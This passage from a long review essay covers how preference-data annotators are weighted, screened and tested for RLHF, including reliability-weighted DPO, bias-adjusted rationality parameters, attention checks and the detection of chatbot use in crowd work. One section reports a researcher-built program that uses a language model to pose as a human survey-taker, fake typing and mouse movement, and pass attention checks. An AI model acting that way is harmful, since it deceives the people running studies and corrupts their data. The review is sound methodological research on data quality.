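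Filtering by stated confidence removed only 4% of the labels, yet it achieved about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard and much less on AlpacaEval. It is a low-effort alternative worth trying first for developers who can ask annotators how sure they are.

Much of RGPO's effect may come from exclusion. Ties made up 29% of MultiPref pairs under RGPO, compared with 12% under ordinary voting, and both versions dropped their ties. RGPO therefore trained on 7,424 pairs instead of 9,177, or 19% fewer. Training time also fell by 19%. Huang and colleagues credit this partly to cleaner data, but the smaller dataset is enough to explain it. They did not test whether dropping the same number of pairs by a simpler rule, such as how evenly the votes split, would work as well.

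The size of the gain is uncertain too. The paper lists one random seed, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary between training runs. Across six values of $\lambda$, the Arena-Hard score moved unevenly between 44.3% and 46.6%. All six beat plain DPO, but the main result, a gain of 2.9 points, comes from the best of them. The average gain was 1.6 points.

The HelpSteer2 results are only weak evidence about the reliability of individual people, because the public data has no annotator identities. Huang and colleagues instead used each judgment's position in the list for its pair, treating all the first judgments as the work of "annotator 0", all the second as the work of "annotator 1", and so on. These six stand-ins received reliabilities from 0.48 to 0.70, which the researchers see as a sign of systematic differences. But the positions may differ for reasons unrelated to the people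 who made the judgments. For instance, if only contested pairs have a fifth judgment, the fifth position will look unreliable regardless of who made those judgments.

MultiPref does include annotator identities, and its lowest reliability scores mostly belonged to people who had labeled very few pairs. Twenty labels are too few to grade anyone precisely. Even with a perfect answer key, the measured accuracy of an annotator who is right 80% of the time would have a standard error of 9 percentage points. Weighting avoids a cutoff but still means judging some annotators on very little evidence.

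### A weight for each comparison

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, which rules out comparing annotators with one another. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, use the language model's own disagreement with a label instead. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the reported preference, their method replaces it with

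$$v\,p + (1 - v)(1 - p)$$

Each comparison has its own reliability $v$. When $v = 1$, training treats the label as correct, as in ordinary DPO, and when $v = 0$, it reverses the label. When $v = 1/2$, the expression equals $1/2$ for any $p$, so the label has no effect.

Training begins with ordinary DPO. The method then keeps $v$ at 1 wherever the model's preference matches the label or conflicts with it only mildly, lowers $v$ where the conflict is strong, and trains the model again. This works only if most labels are correct. Reversing every label and replacing every $v$ with $1 - v$ fits the data equally well, so the initial DPO training has to bring the model closer to the correct solution than to the reversed one.

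A single label gives limited evidence of whether it has been reversed. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is equally likely to be intact or reversed, even someone who knows the true score gap $d$ will misclassify it with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. The error rate is 20% for a pair on which careful annotators prefer A 80% of the time and 50% for an evenly matched pair, so no method of this kind can screen labels on closely matched pairs.

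The researchers randomly reversed up to 30% of the labels in a set of 19,852 comparisons, then used ordinary DPO and a weighted version to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A reward model compared each version's answers with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels. With 30% of labels reversed, ordinary DPO won 34.5% of the time and the weighted version won 55.1%.

The improvement is large, but it doesn't seem to depend on finding the bad labels. The method caught only about 30% of the reversed labels and flagged 11 to 13% of the good ones. It won 52.8% of comparisons even when no labels had been reversed. A rival method, PLC-DPO, did equally well on average while applying its corrections to good and bad labels alike.

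Random reversals are also easier to correct for than systematic ones. In a separate simulation, Luo and colleagues tied the reversals to a feature unrelated to the true preference, much as annotators might share a liking for long answers. Ordinary DPO learned a preference direction about 34 degrees from the true one. Reliability weights reduced the error to 32 degrees, while training on the correct labels would have reduced it to 9.

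### Rationality parameters

Another approach adjusts $\beta$, the measure of an annotator's reliability in $\sigma(\beta(r_A - r_B))$ (also called the rationality parameter). Liu and colleagues point out that one fixed $\beta$ per person is restrictive, since the same person may judge some kinds of prompts well and others badly. Some researchers therefore let $\beta$ vary with the type of prompt, and others predict it from the annotator's background. Using background looks less promising for inconsistency, because it explained little about the harm ratings in PluriHarms.

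Lowering $\beta$ differs from lowering a training weight. Suppose 80% of a group votes for A. With $\beta = 1$ the fitted score gap is 1.39, but with $\beta = 0.5$ it is 2.77, because a group that noisy would reach 80% only if A were much better. If the whole group shares a bias and no one else judged the pair, lowering $\beta$ can increase the bias in the scores. When $\beta$ is near zero, though, each label has little effect on the scores during training.

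*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) lowers $\beta$ when a language model flags a choice as possibly reflecting a cognitive bias. One of its examples is the Linda problem. After reading that Linda is outspoken and concerned about discrimination, most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

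A language model acting as judge produces a score $D$ between 0 and 1 for how likely the annotator's chosen answer is to reflect a bias, and the parameter becomes

$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big)$$

In the larger experiment, Horter and colleagues set $k = 30$ and $\theta = 0.4$, which makes $\beta$ fall from 0.95 to 0.05 as $D$ rises from 0.3 to 0.5. This is close to a cutoff, so here too a method designed for weighting works mostly by exclusion.

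That experiment used nearly 30,000 test cases from a collection designed to reveal cognitive biases. The researchers created the labels rather than collecting them from people. For each question, three labels favored the biased answer and one favored the unbiased answer. The model chose the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before training, 1.8% after training with a fixed $\beta$, and 67.6% with the adjusted $\beta$.

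The simulated annotators favored the wrong answer on every question, so the information about which answer was right must have come from the judge. The results by type of bias support this: adjusting $\beta$ raised accuracy by over 80 points for the 21 types on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four on which it was less than 55% accurate. The researchers did not compare their method with training directly on the judge's verdicts, which would show whether the human labels add anything.

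A smaller experiment with 205 questions tested whether it is enough to know that a question invites bias. Horter and colleagues kept the score for the situation but removed the record of which answer the annotator had chosen. Accuracy fell to 9.4%, about the same as with no adjustment. Reducing the influence of every label on a question equally leaves the balance of votes unchanged. The same problem would arise with any condition that affects everyone who judges a pair, such as a confusing instruction.

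### When no single preference is the true one

All these methods assume that each pair has one true preference behind its labels. Horter and colleagues assume that bias can hide people's true preferences, and they acknowledge that letting a language model overrule explicit feedback risks paternalism. They respond that they do so only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. That defense is persuasive for the Linda problem, which has a provable answer, but much less so for a choice between a warm reply and a brisk one.

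Huang and colleagues also state the assumption, adding that the inferred preference is a statistical summary and need not be objectively correct. But RGPO still grades annotators against that summary. Suppose annotators split by taste on 30% of pairs, and the inferred label always follows the majority. A minority annotator who never makes a mistake will match the inferred label on 70% of pairs, the same as a majority annotator who clicks the wrong answer on 30% of pairs.

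Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated this situation with 150 annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in another. As the two groups disagreed about more items, the Dawid-Skene method and similar techniques increasingly missed the minority's view while still recovering the majority's. Ivey and colleagues propose inferring a separate label for each group, which requires knowing in advance which groups matter. Developers cannot use reliability estimates to decide whether they should preserve such differences, because that is a question about values.

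Shared mistakes cause trouble even when a right answer exists. Return to the three annotators with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, but suppose the last two share a misunderstanding and always give the same answer. The better annotator still agrees with each of them 58% of the time, but they now agree with each other 100% of the time. The equation for $p_1$ becomes

$$\left(p_1 - \tfrac12\right)^2 = \frac{0.08 \times 0.08}{2 \times 0.50} = 0.0064$$

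The best annotator's estimated accuracy drops to 58%, while the other two are estimated to be 100% accurate, so their shared mistake gets the highest possible weight. Majority voting would also have chosen their answer, but the Dawid-Skene method would report it as certain.

Real annotators sometimes make the same mistakes. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project to find names in text in which several people tended to miss the same hard names. More recent evidence comes from language models used as annotators. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, construct a case with three annotators in which ignoring shared errors yields the wrong label with near certainty, even though the calculation uses each annotator's true accuracy. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used the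 Dawid-Skene method to estimate an upper limit on how often two models wrongly agree, and found that this estimated limit can fall below the measured rate.

A few gold questions, whose answers the designers have fixed in advance, would expose the two annotators who share a misunderstanding, because those two would get about 40% of the questions wrong. But the questions need defensible answers, and a developer has to anticipate the misunderstanding well enough to test for it.

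These methods infer reliability from the labels, or from a language model's assessment of the labels. None of them measures comprehension, time pressure, conflicts of interest or emotional state, so the cause of a low score is unknown. An average can also hide a temporary condition. An annotator who is right 90% of the time when rested and 60% when tired, and who produces equal numbers of labels in each state, gets an accuracy of 75%. The resulting voting weight of 1.10 is half the appropriate weight for labels made when rested and nearly three times the appropriate weight for labels made when tired.

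If a developer had recorded when the annotator was tired, they could use the Dawid-Skene method to estimate separate matrices for the labels given while tired and while rested, as if two people had given them. Comparing the matrices would show whether fatigue had made this annotator less accurate, provided that the other annotators didn't make the same mistakes.

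## The case for keeping all annotators and improving the task

People give two reasons for keeping every annotator and improving the task. Some argue that disagreement between annotators carries information about ambiguity and differing values, so screening can exclude a group's views while appearing to remove noise. Others argue that many errors come from the task itself, so new annotators would make the same mistakes.

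### Disagreement as information

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) argues that annotators often disagree because the material is ambiguous rather than because someone made a mistake. If half of annotators find a joke insulting and half don't, recording a single verdict discards the evidence that the joke is borderline.

Later researchers extended the argument from ambiguity to values. The creators of PRISM collected ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries and found that preferences about AI answers are subjective and depend on context. (The inconsistent ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM are a different matter, because there people disagreed with themselves.)

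Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, studied disagreement in Malaysia, where even the date of independence has two defensible answers: the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963. The researchers recruited 20 Malaysians and gave each of 107 locally relevant prompts to three of them, who marked three AI answers as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two of the answers. On those prompts, a developer who keeps only the most popular answer would discard at least one other that most annotators accepted.

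That percentage doesn't show whether participants shared cultural perspectives or simply marked generously. They accepted 65% of the answers they judged. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. Chua and colleagues report that some of the discarded answers reflected coherent local or practical viewpoints.

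The loss is smaller when developers fit a reward model to every annotator's choices, because equally popular answers then get the same score. But tied scores don't show whether two communities disagree about the answers or nobody cares which one is chosen.

### How the choice of annotators changes a model

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how trained models differ depending on who supplies the ratings. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated AI answers to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. On emotional awareness, Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did, and conservatives rated them 27% higher than liberals did. These percentages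 come from a regression on a five-point scale and probably describe odds, not differences in average score.

The researchers then trained seven language models with DPO, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' instead of conservatives' ratings raised emotional awareness scores by nearly 5 points, as did training on White instead of Black participants' ratings. A language model scored the outputs, and its scores may match liberal and White annotators' idea of emotional awareness, so these gains don't show that those annotators are better judges.

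The results also suggest how much it might matter if a screen excluded one group more than another. Replacing an all-male pool with an all-female one changed toxicity by 3.5 points. If the effect is proportional, a screen that cut women's share of the pool from 50% to 40% would change it by about a third of a point. But the average could hide larger changes on particular topics. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, cites an experiment in which changing the makeup of a simulated jury altered 14% of verdicts on toxicity.

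Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement. The table shows how far each lowered toxicity compared with the models before training.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each item | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| First annotator's rating | 0.146 |
| Unanimous items only | 0.039 |

The paper concludes that disagreement carries a useful signal, but the amount of data may explain much of the pattern. Annotators disagreed about roughly 85% of the 1,761 items, which would leave only about 260 unanimous ones, while the full set has 5,475 individual ratings. Comparing the average rating with the first annotator's rating is fairer, since both should give one label per item. The average did much better, but it would also do better if the differences between annotators were random errors. The experiment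 therefore supports using several people's opinions but doesn't show that their disagreements were meaningful.

The study by Ali and colleagues also provides little evidence about keeping all annotators, because they did not train a model with the people they had excluded. They had already removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing a 15-minute survey in under five minutes, or giving suspicious patterns of answers.

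### Which annotators do filters remove?

Developers usually throw away the labels of annotators they reject, which makes it hard to check whether a filter removed the right people. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) considered 22 datasets for *Balancing Quality and Variation* and found only two that met their needs. In one, 123 people judged 350 items about AI safety. In the other, 207 people on Amazon's crowdwork platform answered 16 questions about their working experiences. Using evidence such as attention checks and manual review, the datasets' creators had identified 15% of the first group and 19% of the second as spammers.

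Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators by three common methods and removed those with the lowest scores. One method was average agreement with the other annotators. Another, MACE, resembles the Dawid-Skene method and estimates how often each person gives the true answer instead of spamming. Aroyo and Welty designed the third, CrowdTruth, to penalize people less for disagreeing about ambiguous items.

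On the safety data, MACE and average agreement were slightly better at identifying spammers than a baseline of removing nobody, but only while they removed few people. The best results came from removing the lowest-scoring 2 to 4%. On the survey data, no method beat the baseline. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine annotators. CrowdTruth reduced the variety of opinions fastest, even though it was designed to account for disagreement.

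The filters failed partly because they look for erratic answers. Most spammers in these datasets were indistinguishable from genuine annotators, and the recognizable ones tended to give the same answer repeatedly. For example, suppose 60% of annotators label each item safe and 40% label it unsafe. A spammer who always clicks "safe" agrees with 60% of the other labels, while a careful annotator who always sides with the minority agrees with only 40%. A filter based on agreement would remove the careful annotator first.

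These results are about labels, not trained models, and Fleisig and colleagues don't report the demographics of the people each filter removed. There is little direct evidence that screening removes some groups more than others. Munir and colleagues cite a finding that 42% of experiments dropped minorities during data preparation because their categories were too small, and another that automated quality filters disproportionately excluded LGBTQ+ people and older women. However, both findings are about dataset cleaning, not tests of annotators.

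Screening can also affect the people who stay. According to Munir and colleagues, annotators who fear losing pay suppress their own views and guess what the client wants. Agreement would then rise while the labels became less informative.

### Three roles for an annotator

Whether a dissenting annotator should stay depends on why the developer asked for an opinion. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

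- **Extension.** Annotators apply the designers' own judgment to cases that the designers have no time to consider.
- **Evidence.** Annotators help the designers find out something, either a fact or what a community believes or prefers.
- **Authority.** Annotators represent the public, and their decision counts because of who they are, even if the designers disagree.

OpenAI's selection test for InstructGPT fits the extension role. The company said it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences, so it made sense to choose annotators who agreed with the researchers. Rawls's worry about circularity doesn't apply, because OpenAI did not need the agreement as independent evidence that the researchers were right. The same test would be self-defeating if the company wanted to learn what the public finds offensive.

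Coyne recommends choosing the annotators' role to suit the question. Designers may decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, so annotators can extend the designers' judgment. A question about the correct dose of a drug needs factual evidence, and one about offensive words needs evidence about a community's standards. Representatives with authority should decide whether a chatbot takes a stance on a political controversy.

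Coyne does not apply these roles to comprehension, time pressure, conflicts of interest or emotional state, but they have fairly clear implications.

| Role | Misunderstood the task | Rushed | Stands to gain | Upset or tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Retrain or exclude | Screen if answers depart from the designers' views | Screen if the stake conflicts with the designers' views | Screen if answers depart from the designers' views |
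| Evidence about facts | Exclude or give less weight | Give less weight if accuracy falls | Give less weight, unless the stake brings knowledge | Give less weight if accuracy falls |
| Evidence about a community | Explain and ask again | Allow more time | Keep if the stake is as common in the community | Keep if the answer caused the feeling |
| Authority | Explain and ask again | Allow more time | Keep, unless someone is paying for the vote | Offer a rest and another vote |

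When annotators speak for a community or hold authority, dropping those who misread the task or rush through it makes the pool less representative, so it is better to explain the question again or allow more time. US states once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, and a reading test for annotators who represent the public would raise a similar concern. A developer loses little by dropping annotators who make these mistakes if their role is to extend the designers' judgment or supply evidence about facts.

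The roles differ most over conflicts of interest. Suppose annotators judge a chatbot's answers about disability benefits, and some of them claim those benefits. Their stake is a reason for caution when they judge whether an answer states the rules correctly, although claimants may also know the rules better than most people. The same stake may be the reason they deserve a say in how a chatbot ought to treat claimants. Not every stake deserves protection, however. An annotator who receives a bonus whenever one company's answer wins has no better claim to a say than anyone else. Elections work similarly, since citizens may vote in their own interest but may not sell their votes.

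Developers also need to distinguish distress caused by an answer from distress the annotator already felt. An insensitive answer about miscarriage might upset an annotator who has had one. Distress could make that person a worse judge of the medical details, but it is useful evidence of whether the answer would hurt others in the same position. If the annotator was already upset about an argument at home, the feeling is unrelated to the answer, and the developer could ask again on another day.

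The authority role protects only some annotators from removal. Coyne argues that a lone annotator has no authority, and that a group has it only if its members are a random or representative selection and the developer consents to its authority. Contractors hired through a vendor will often be neither random nor representative. A developer who removes one of them for disagreeing may lose useful evidence, but does not override a public decision.

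### Errors that come from the task

The other argument for keeping annotators is that the task causes many of their errors. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked whether disagreement comes from the items, the annotators or the format of the task. They gave each of 720 items from Anthropic's early preference data to two students from a group of 33 computer science students. The students rated each answer on its own, from 1 to 5, and at a different time chose the better answer in each pair or said that neither was better.

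Overall agreement was similar whether students gave ratings or direct choices, but they disagreed about different items. The amount of disagreement about an item in one format correlated at only 0.2 with the amount in the other. A student's ratings implied the same preference as that student's direct choice only 60% of the time. Two different students gave the same preference about as often, 54% of the time with ratings and 59% with direct choices. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that annotation difficulty depends more on task design than on the items.

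The low correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because two people's answers are a very noisy measure of an item's ambiguity. Suppose half the items are clear, with a 10% chance of disagreement, and half are ambiguous, with a 50% chance. If disagreements occurred independently at these rates, two rounds in the same format would have a correlation of about 0.19. Repeating one format would show how much the pattern of disagreement changes even when the format stays the same.

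The study also compared humans with language models rather than careful annotators with careless ones, so it doesn't measure how much disagreement careless annotators cause. It does show that the format affects the labels. It doesn't show whether clearer instructions would improve them, since the researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested guidance and tools for annotators by training reward models. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks, then added data that the same annotators had checked under three conditions. In the simplest, annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. In the next, a language model also described the task, listed the qualities a good answer should have and wrote a guideline for that item. Under the full procedure, annotators could also use search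 engines and language models, for example to check facts or run code, but had to make the final judgment themselves.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain over the starting model | Gain over bare annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 | n/a |
| Added guidance | 72.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Guidance, search tools and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The researchers measured the gains of 1.1 and 3.2 points relative to the starting model, so the last column better shows what the help achieved. Each condition used a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on these sets before the experiment differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.7-point gain from guidance could therefore be mostly a difference in the data, but the gain from the full procedure is too large for that explanation.

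This is good evidence that tools can improve a reward model without changing the annotators. But the benchmarks include many questions with correct answers, where searching and running code are especially useful, so the results may apply less to matters of taste. The experiment also didn't test screening annotators, so we don't know which approach would have helped more.

Guidance can lead annotators to adopt the priorities of whoever wrote it, which is a drawback for anyone who values disagreement. Adopting those priorities is harmless when annotators are meant to apply the designers' judgment to new cases, but it undermines their independence when they are supposed to represent the public.

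Sometimes annotators lack information about the user. Nobody can say which answer to "Is coffee good for you?" is better without knowing whether the person asking has high blood pressure, and replacing the annotator wouldn't help. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) gave some annotators such details in the form of invented follow-up questions and answers. Three people judged each of 100 examples for each of three pairs of language models, and different people judged them with and without the details.

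When the researchers showed the details to the annotators but left the models' answers unchanged, agreement (the share of judgments that match the majority for an example) rose by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points. None of these increases was statistically significant. When the models also received the details and wrote new answers, agreement was 3.0 to 8.7 points higher than without any details, and only the largest increase was significant. Agreement remained low throughout, at 66% to 76%. Three people answering at random would average 75% if they never called a tie and 63% if they used all three options equally.

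The human verdict on which model was better reversed for two of the three pairs when both the annotators and the models had the context, and for none when only the annotators had it. Supplying context did change the reasons annotators gave, with fewer comments about style and more about content. Malaviya and colleagues used the judgments for evaluation and did not train a model on them.

### What a better task cannot fix

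Improving the task helps annotators who are trying to answer well. Keeping random clicks distorts the record of disagreement, because they do not express a minority view. In the earlier example, they raised the minority's share from 20% to 29%. A developer who wants to preserve real differences of opinion therefore has a reason to remove random clicks, as well as labels from honest annotators who, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, have no preference to report.

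Good instructions don't remove a motive to misreport either. An annotator who earns more when a particular answer wins may understand the task perfectly and still choose the worse answer.

Even projects that seek diverse opinions remove some annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* relied mainly on extra guidance, but it also removed more than 350 annotators who had failed multiple quality or performance checks. The grounds for removal included copying and pasting feedback and apparently using AI tools to write it, which a developer can object to without judging anyone's opinions.

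Attention checks can avoid penalizing opinions too. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) included four checks among the posts it asked people to label. Two told the annotator which label to choose. The other two were posts that all previous annotators, from every country in the study, had labeled the same way. The study kept only people who passed all four checks, and nobody could fail by holding an unusual view of a contested post. However, the checks were easy, so passing them shows that someone was paying attention but gives little indication of whether they understood the difficult posts.

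## Does testing comprehension identify better judgments?

An annotator comparing two answers about blood pressure drugs might skim them, misread the instructions or misunderstand one of the answers. Or the annotator might understand everything but know too little medicine to spot a mistake. Each of these four problems needs its own test, though people often call them all poor comprehension.

| What the annotator needs | Usual measure | What passing shows | What it leaves open |
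|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | An attention check, such as an instruction to pick a particular option | The annotator read that item | Whether they read or understood the others |
| Understanding of the instructions | A quiz or practice items | They can apply the rules to clear cases | Whether they apply them well to close calls |
| Understanding of the two answers | A gold question, or a record of what they read | They chose the intended answer, or looked at the words | Whether they understood other pairs |
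| Knowledge of the subject | A degree, work experience or a subject test | They know the field in general | Whether they know the facts in this pair |

Developers often test both comprehension and agreement with their own judgments. When Meta hired annotators for *Llama 2* (2023), it tested their grasp of its guidelines and their reading and writing. In one of its four tests, candidates graded and ranked answers in 31 questions and had to agree with Meta's team on more than 26 to pass. Someone who agreed with the team 73% of the time, the typical rate among OpenAI's selected annotators for InstructGPT, would have about a 5% chance of passing. Either Meta's questions were clearer than ordinary comparisons, or the test selected people who shared the team's taste.

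Researchers can reduce this risk by testing only clear cases. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), DeepMind wrote examples that anyone who understood the task should answer correctly, and used data only from people who got at least 75% of them right. Even in clear cases, annotators may have good reasons for a wrong answer. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) used harmless images as attention checks, and the researchers reviewed failures by hand to see whether the annotator had chosen "unsure" or explained the choice.

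### How many people fail, and what excluding them changes

Failure rates range from about 1% to two-thirds. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) excluded only four of 424 people from a pool that the recruitment platform Prolific had already vetted for AI work. *Designing Value-Centered Consent Interfaces* (2024) excluded 414 of 621 submissions, mostly because of Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older platform with fewer controls. Failure rates also depend on how difficult the check is. *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI* excluded 31% of 2,000 people, and cites earlier research in which 5 to 9% of participants failed easy checks and about 60% failed demanding ones.

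The pass rule also affects who gets excluded. Suppose a survey has two checks with five options each, and a careful person answers each one incorrectly 5% of the time. Excluding anyone who fails either check removes 96% of random clickers but also about 10% of careful people. Excluding only those who fail both removes almost no careful people but keeps 36% of random clickers.

*A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022) reports the most detailed test of screening before the work begins. To find people to judge summaries of documents, the researchers recruited 200 experienced MTurk workers, explained six criteria with examples, and asked each worker to judge three summaries. Sixty-two workers failed an attention check hidden in the last summary. Only 26 passed the check and made at most one mistake, and 12 of those also completed a further task of about an hour.

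Excluding the 62 people who failed the attention check raised agreement on the test from 0.25 to 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a new task, agreement was 0.53 among eight of the 12 finalists, compared with 0.08 among 276 workers who had not gone through selection.

However, the finalists' scores on 50 questions had a correlation of only 0.03 with experts' scores. The confidence interval runs from −0.61 to 0.65, so the finalists might have matched the experts well or not at all. The procedure found people who agreed with one another, at a cost of about $43 each, but the study doesn't show that they were right. The study also didn't train a model on their labels.

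### Who fails, and would training help?

There is little evidence on how failure rates on comprehension checks vary with education or language, partly because researchers often exclude the relevant people in advance. DeepMind, for example, admitted only native English speakers with a degree, so it has no results for anyone else.

Limited English seems to explain some bad data. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Leib Litman, who found that many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little or no English and filled out surveys for money. A developer has good reason not to have them judge English text. But an English comprehension test would also exclude honest annotators who could judge answers well in another language. Translating the task would keep them.

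None of these studies compares training with exclusion. Zhang, Mille and colleagues trained everyone before the test and asked them to restate the instructions in their own words, but 87% still failed to qualify. One short lesson was evidently not enough for most people to pass, but the study had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much the lesson helped.

*From Assistance to Autonomy* is a plan for a study of attitudes to AI in surgery. People who fail a comprehension question will see the whole scenario again and get a second attempt. The researchers will exclude them only if they fail twice on at least two of the four scenarios. This would separate people who misread something from people who can't or won't do the task. To compare this approach with immediate exclusion, a developer could retrain a random half of the annotators who fail, then check whether their later labels match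 an outside standard as well as those of people who passed the first time.

### Language models can pass the tests

A person may pass a comprehension test with help, or a program may pass it with no person involved. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that takes surveys using OpenAI's o4-mini model. It keeps a consistent fictional identity, waits for a realistic reading time, moves the mouse and makes typing mistakes. Westwood gave it 20 attention checks, nine of which tested reading comprehension, 300 times each. It passed 99.8% of the 6,000 attempts, failing 10. It also declined most tasks so hard for humans that completing them would raise suspicion, such as writing code in an old programming language.

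This shows that software can pass such checks, but not that it is common among survey respondents. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for it on seven platforms. They first tested 211 people in person to find checks that humans rarely fail. The five best checks included typing patterns and instructions in transparent text that only software would read. At least one of the five was failed by 2.4% of the people tested in person, 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on MTurk.

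Excluding the flagged respondents lowered the average MTurk rating from 2.33 to 1.22 on a question about whether using AI to complete surveys is ethical. The average among people tested in person was 0.86, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. We'd expect the largest effect on a question about AI use, so the change might be smaller for other questions.

Other estimates are lower. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study funded by Prolific that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of those from MTurk. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake and that outsiders can't check its detector. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in a reply, which the journal rejected, that Westwood and others overstate the danger by conflating distinct risks. One of the reply's authors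 works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

Cost currently limits the use of the most capable software. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked one expert who knew all their checks to build a program, and the checks never caught the final version. But it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Cost would not protect work that pays $400 an hour, because the program took 22.5 minutes and an annotator would earn $150 in that time. Those better-paid jobs would need stricter identity checks.

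A real person who consults a chatbot is harder to detect. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33 to 46% of MTurk workers used language models to summarize text. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about drones in mid-2025 and suspected chatbot use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk.

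Copying text is a weaker sign of chatbot use. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of Prolific participants in a pilot study tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), which asked people to judge posts about well-being, flagged 38% of participants at a screening stage that looked for copied text. Some may have been pasting into a chatbot, but others may have been looking up a word or moving their own draft.

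Attempts to stop crowd workers from using language models have had mixed results. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) found that asking people not to use them and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut estimated use by about half. Xu and Malkin found no suspected use among 50 Prolific participants asked to avoid AI, but at most four of the 50 in the comparison group had used it, so the difference could easily be chance. When they disabled copy and paste on MTurk, data quality fell.

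Most of these studies looked for AI use in surveys or written work, but a preference label is a single click, which leaves no text to inspect. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing annotators with one another after accounting for what a language model would have answered. For example, among the pairs on which the model prefers A, a developer could check whether two annotators tend to choose B on the same ones. If they do, they share information that did not come from the model. Annotators who never depart from the model may be copying it, or they may be honest people judging easy pairs.

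Whether this help is a problem depends on the annotator's role. Liu, Zeng and colleagues deliberately gave their annotators search tools and language models, and their reward model improved. But an annotator asked for a personal preference supplies nothing useful by passing on a chatbot's. If many annotators consult the same chatbot, its biases become systematic errors, and the high agreement between annotators makes the labels look reliable.

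### What annotators read

A record of what someone read is harder to interpret than a pass or fail, but it covers every pair, not just the test items. *Tracing How Annotators Think* introduced PreferRead, a dataset of such records. The researchers took 1,000 items from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's early preference data and blurred all the text, so annotators had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Each of 300 Prolific participants judged ten items, and three people judged each item. Items averaged 356 words.

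In 54% of trials, annotators returned to a section they had already left, most often the answer they ended up choosing. They tended to skip the ends of answers, and they skipped more of the rejected answer (about 22 words) than of the chosen one (about 16). Overall agreement was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Re-reading was significantly more common among annotators who agreed, which the researchers take as a sign that deliberate review goes with better annotation. But the link is very weak, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06 if the test covered all 3,000 judgments. Going back and forth between the two answers was more common among annotators who disagreed, and that link is equally weak. Returning once may be a final check, while returning repeatedly suggests indecision, so a screen that only counted re-reading would not distinguish the two.

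Annotators who disagreed had looked at 57% of the words on average, almost the same as the 58% for those who agreed. Nobody would be expected to reach 100%, because readers pass quickly over short, predictable words. This is evidence against excluding people just for leaving an answer unfinished. An annotator may not need to finish an answer to judge it, for example if the first paragraph recommends a dangerous dose.

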